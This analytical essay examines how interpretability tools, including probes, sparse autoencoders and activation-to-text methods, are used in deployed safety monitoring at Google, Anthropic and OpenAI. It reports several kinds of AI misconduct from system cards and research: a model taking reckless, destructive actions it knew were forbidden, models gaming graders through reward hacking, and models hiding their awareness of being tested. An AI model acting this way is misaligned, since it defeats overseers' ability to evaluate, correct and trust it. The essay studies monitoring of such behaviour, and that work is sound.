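*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe adds almost nothing to the cost of the service, whereas having a second language model check every request may double it.

The main difficulty was length. Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, and a harmful request may take up only a few dozen of them. Suppose a probe gives each token a score, with positive scores meaning harm. A 10,000-token prompt has 20 harmful tokens that score 8, and the rest score −1. The average is

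$$\frac{20 \times 8 + 9980 \times (-1)}{10000} \approx -0.98,$$

which is almost the same as for a harmless prompt. A probe that averages over ten tokens at a time and keeps the highest result would return 8. But a long prompt also gives such a probe more chances to raise a false alarm, and one design that relied on the highest-scoring tokens flagged 82% of long, harmless requests.

Kramár and colleagues wanted a probe that they could train only on short prompts and still use on long ones, because training an existing design on long prompts cost 22 times as much. They chose one that combines short windows with attention, a learned weighting of the tokens.

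| Method | Attacks missed in long prompts | Long ordinary requests flagged | Overall weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Selected probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to judge the request | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

In the overall error, a false alarm on ordinary traffic has ten times the weight of a missed attack, because nearly all real requests are harmless. The selected probe's error was close to that of Gemini 2.5 Flash, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. When the probe decided the clear cases and sent about 8% of requests to Flash, the error was lower than with either method alone, although the error bars were wide. Every method still missed some attacks, and the new designs did little to stop attackers who adapt to the defence.

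Kramár and colleagues write that their findings "directly informed" Google's deployment of probes against cyberattacks in Gemini, an unusually clear statement that interpretability research changed a deployed system. They do not say which probe design Google deployed. Their results come from prepared test sets and do not show how often the live probes flag a request.

Public research contributed to this work, including a study that depended on Google's own public release, Gemma Scope. Kramár and colleagues credit the attention probe to Kantamneni and colleagues, whose 2025 study tested whether Gemma Scope's sparse autoencoders (SAEs) improve classifiers. But an attention probe contains no SAE, and researchers could have devised it without one. Joshua Engels is an author of both papers, so the idea may have reached the Gemini project through him rather than through the published study.

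The SAEs may also have had a negative influence. In March 2025, Google DeepMind researchers found that SAE probes did worse than a linear probe at detecting harmful requests, and none of the designs in the main 2026 comparison uses SAE features. The earlier result is a plausible reason, though Kramár and colleagues do not give it as one, and Google could have run that experiment without publishing any SAEs.

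### Anthropic's probe-based classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are filters meant to block requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that needs less computation because it first screens every exchange with a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations. If the probe's score is high enough, a fine-tuned version of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange, and the final decision combines the two scores.

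Anthropic compared four versions of its filter.

| System | Computing cost, relative to the previous generation | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 test attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150% | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| A small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| A probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 0.005 | 0.050% |

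The saving in computation is the strongest result. The headline figure of about 40 times compares the probe system with the alternative that used the most computation. Better classifiers and software had already reduced that computation by a factor of 5.4 without a probe, and the final system with the probe reduced what remained by a factor of about eight.

The evidence that the probe made the filter safer is weaker. Testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. If the new system were as vulnerable as the one with two classifiers, testers would have found 1.7 on average in that many attempts, and one or none nearly half the time by chance. The new system also refused slightly more real traffic than the two before it.

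Cunningham and colleagues also found that, on a fixed set of about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, the probe was nearly as good as the Haiku classifier, and the two together did better than either alone. Their mistakes overlapped less than those of two ordinary classifiers, so each could catch attacks that the other missed.

The probe's score determines which exchanges get a closer look. The study informed an engineering decision about whether Anthropic could afford to screen every exchange, and it plainly could. Cunningham and colleagues write that the system "is used to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5". But the traffic figures come from a shadow deployment in December 2025, which normally means that software records what it would have done without acting on it. These figures are therefore weak evidence of how the filter performs once it can refuse requests.

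Safeguards can also determine who may use a model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents two versions of the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, so Anthropic makes it available to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. If probes are among those safeguards, interpretability helps determine what Anthropic can sell.

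Anthropic's probe does not appear to derive from any released tool. Cunningham and colleagues build on published academic research on linear probes from 2016 onwards, and on a 2025 method for concentrating training on the most informative tokens. They mention SAE classifiers only as related work. Nobody outside Anthropic could have trained the probe, because training it requires access to Claude's activations.

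### Interpretability evidence in Claude's system cards

Anthropic publishes a system card, a report on tests and risks, with each major Claude model. Since Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, the cards have included evidence from inside the model. Much of this evidence concerns evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. A model that behaves well only when it notices a test could pass the tests and still misbehave with real users.

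The model's written reasoning may not reveal this awareness. According to Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, Anthropic looked for unspoken signs of it in the activations of Claude Mythos Preview. The researchers then suppressed those signs and checked whether the model behaved differently.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of tests normally and in 6% when researchers suppress its awareness of being tested. The 1% would then be too low an estimate of how often it misbehaves with real users. But steering can damage a model in other ways, so researchers would also need to suppress unrelated features by a similar amount and see whether misbehaviour rises just as much.

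The Mythos Preview card includes white-box analyses, which look inside the model. A summary called *White-Box Interpretability* describes an SAE trained on a layer about two-thirds of the way through a snapshot of the model. Its features had labels such as "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". Anthropic identified the features that mattered to the output by using gradients, which estimate how much a small change in each feature would affect it. These labels can mislead in the same ways as those on Neuronpedia, and outsiders cannot test them by entering their own sentences.

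Anthropic used natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which translate activations into text, to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the NLAs revealed cases in which Claude believed it was being tested but did not say so. The researchers checked these findings with other methods, such as varying the prompt.

Later system cards describe using such methods to study misconduct. Anthropic's summary of its alignment assessment of Claude Mythos 5 reports that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal. Interpretability analyses indicated that the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. This could affect the choice of remedy, because clearer instructions are less likely to help if a model already knows an action is forbidden.

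Digital Applied (2026), a company blog that summarised the card, reports that in coding environments where the model had a strong opportunity to cheat the grader, about 24% of training episodes contained hidden awareness of being graded, and 6% were actively exploitative. The model almost never mentioned this awareness in writing. The awareness affected how the model presented its work, for instance leading it to add hedges, but did not affect the code.

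Anthropic used all this evidence to assess how a model was likely to behave, but it is much less clear whether any of it changed what Anthropic did next. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that NLAs "helped diagnose safety-relevant behaviors", which is a weaker claim than that Anthropic retrained or delayed Opus 4.6 because of them. The summary for Mythos 5 describes what the model seemed to know but mentions no change of plan. Anthropic may have acted on these findings without saying so, or their main effect may have been a more accurate public account of the model.

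The order of events also makes it unlikely that public releases led to this work. Anthropic used NLAs on Opus 4.6 before it published the method and code in May 2026. It had been training SAEs on Claude since at least 2024, so it did not need SAEs released by others.

Researchers' careers are a more plausible link. Subhash Kantamneni led the influential 2025 study of Gemma Scope, Google's free SAEs, and later became a lead author of Anthropic's NLA paper. The study may have helped Kantamneni move to Anthropic, but there is no public evidence that it did.

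### Goodfire and Transluce at OpenAI

In September 2026, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would give independent evaluators the same level of access as employees. Two months later, the company announced a pilot with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than what Altman had promised.

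Goodfire has the assignment closest to interpretability. Its researchers will work inside OpenAI and use Goodfire's own platform to analyse models' internals, according to the OpenAI text quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). They will help monitor and debug training runs and improve alignment. Their findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who are expected to use them to improve safety, but Goodfire will also publish some of them.

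OpenAI says that assessors can get access to model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs. With that access, they could learn far more than Goodfire could from a public interface, and their findings could lead directly to changes in how OpenAI trains a model. As of November 2026, no published result showed that this had happened.

Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and cheating, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. From early December, Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read the models' unedited reasoning, selected tests and many transcripts. Transluce has published research on tracing circuits through neurons, but the review it describes relies mostly on text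 rather than activations.

The agreement limits what the public will learn:

- OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information from its report.
- Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI keeps for internal use.
- OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, although Transluce can report which ones it refused.
- An unredacted version goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

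Transluce accepts no payment, and OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, and the two organisations intend to follow up with a broader assessment in early 2027. In early December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's complaint that OpenAI had narrowed Apollo's part of the pilot, and that this might prevent Apollo from reaching a firm conclusion.

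Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work, which seems right. OpenAI has brought in a company with rare expertise, which is different from its engineers adopting that company's public tool. Ember's public interface had closed months earlier, and the SAEs Goodfire released were for other developers' models, such as Llama and DeepSeek-R1. If Goodfire's work improves a future OpenAI model, the credit may belong to Goodfire's staff and private software rather than its public releases.

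Goodfire's earlier releases could still have helped it win the work by building its reputation. But the talks that The Information reported were already under way in the summer, so Nick Cammarata's October essay on neurons and Goodfire's November neuron atlas cannot have started them, though both may have helped later.

### Goodfire's reward-hacking monitors

Goodfire had published relevant research two months before the pilot. Reward hacking means getting a high score through a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task, such as copying a hidden answer. It is a serious problem in training because rewarding a model for cheating can teach it to cheat again.

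In September 2026, Goodfire studied three open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three common tests of AI agents. It found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs, depending on the model and test. Goodfire's examples include reciting a memorised solution when told to work one out, so the rates cover much more than dramatic cases such as breaking into a grading system.

The researchers found a direction associated with cheating by taking the difference between average activations on simple, artificial coding examples. To check what it meant, they looked for ordinary internet texts that activated it strongly. One was about computer makers who design machines to do well on speed tests without being fast in normal use. Another described an image-processing system that hid information for itself in a picture. Neither text resembles the coding examples, which suggests that the direction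 represents something broader than a style of code.

Goodfire then trained probes to detect reward hacking. It reports that the probes caught cases missed by a language model reading the written reasoning, and that they also worked well on data outside their training data. A developer could use such a probe to pause a training run, or to find impossible tasks that lead models to cheat and fix those tasks before training continues.

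No one is publicly known to have used the probes on a deployed system. Goodfire ran them on other companies' models and was still researching how the interventions might reduce cheating. Goodfire's assignment at OpenAI includes monitoring training runs, which would be an obvious use for the probes, but OpenAI's description of the assignment does not mention them.

A second Goodfire project came closer to a developer's training process. The nonprofit Ai2 publishes the data, intermediate checkpoints and training recipes for its Olmo models. Goodfire used them to investigate why preference training had made Olmo more willing to comply with harmful requests. In preference training, a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Goodfire traced part of the problem to pairs in which the "better" answer complied and the "worse" one discouraged the request, then tested targeted changes.

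The same method found a problem that nobody would have thought to test for. Preference training had made Olmo more willing to write fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the fish. Goodfire's experiments would become deployment practice if Ai2 released a model trained on the corrected data.

### Why released tools are hard to find in deployed systems

An SAE works only on the model it was trained for, so Google cannot load Gemma Scope into Gemini. This is the most obvious obstacle, and it explains why the leading proprietary models do not use the weights of released tools. But a laboratory can train its own SAE, so it does not explain why the methods are so rare in live monitoring. Anthropic trained one for Mythos Preview and used it for an audit, while its published filter for weapons-related requests uses a probe.

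The availability of simple probes better explains that difference. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe reading every layer of a mid-sized model needs several hundred thousand arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate model with 4 billion parameters. An SAE would require more computation and usually detect known kinds of misuse less well than a simple probe would. SAEs and NLAs are better suited to audits, because researchers often look for unknown problems and can use much more computation on each conversation.

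If this explanation is right, released SAEs should have the most effect on exploratory work before a model is deployed and the least on live monitoring. The known cases mostly fit this pattern, though Rakuten is an exception.

Laboratories also build tools in private and publish them later, if at all. Anthropic's NLAs are the clearest example. Alibaba may be another, since the team that makes Qwen also made Qwen-Scope, and the Qwen-Scope paper demonstrates uses in training. In such cases the release is unlikely to have changed how the laboratory builds or monitors its own models. It is more likely to have helped smaller companies that build products on Gemma, Llama or Qwen and have no interpretability team.

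Those companies are also the least likely to publish a technical report. A business that used Gemma Scope to debug a customer-service chatbot would gain little by announcing it. Security is another reason not to publish, because details of a filter can help people get around it. Even Google and Anthropic, which have published a lot about their probes, have not described everything they run.

Private development and the success of simple probes probably explain most of the missing links between public releases and deployed models at Google and Anthropic. Both companies write detailed papers and would probably have mentioned a released SAE that made a decisive contribution. For smaller companies, the evidence is too poor to say. Released tools may have little effect there, or a modest effect that nobody reports.

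### Separating non-use from non-disclosure

Silence is informative only if users would normally speak up. Let $u$ be the share of companies that use a released tool on a deployed model, and $d$ the chance that a company using one says so. If a company says nothing, the probability that it uses one anyway is

$$P(\text{use} \mid \text{silence}) = \frac{u(1-d)}{u(1-d) + (1-u)}$$

If 30% of companies use such a tool and 90% of those users disclose it, a company that has disclosed nothing has only about a 4% chance of being a user. If 10% of users disclose it, the chance is about 28%, close to the original 30%. Businesses that run open models are probably closer to the second case, so the lack of public examples is weak evidence that they don't use one.

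An anonymous survey of engineers at these companies would help, especially if it asked which tools they tried, which they rejected and why, and which they still use. If it asked only about tools in production, a company that tested Gemma Scope and then chose a linear probe would count as a non-user, even though the release might have saved it weeks of work. The survey should contact companies at random, because people who like interpretability would be more likely to answer an open invitation.

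Outside assessors with access to a large laboratory's source code and monitoring systems could check directly which interpretability software it runs and where that software came from. Listing the software need not reveal how any safeguard works. OpenAI's pilot gives some assessors roughly this kind of access, but none of the four assignments is to trace the origin of OpenAI's tools. A company could also ask an assessor to redact the list.

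Even a complete list of uses would not show that a release made a difference. To establish that, an assessor would need dated project records, such as design documents, early experiments and messages between engineers. These should show whether engineers started from the public tool or had a working internal version before it came out, in which case the release cannot have given them the idea. Companies could routinely provide some of this evidence in system cards by stating which interpretability result led to which change in training, and what they would have done without it.
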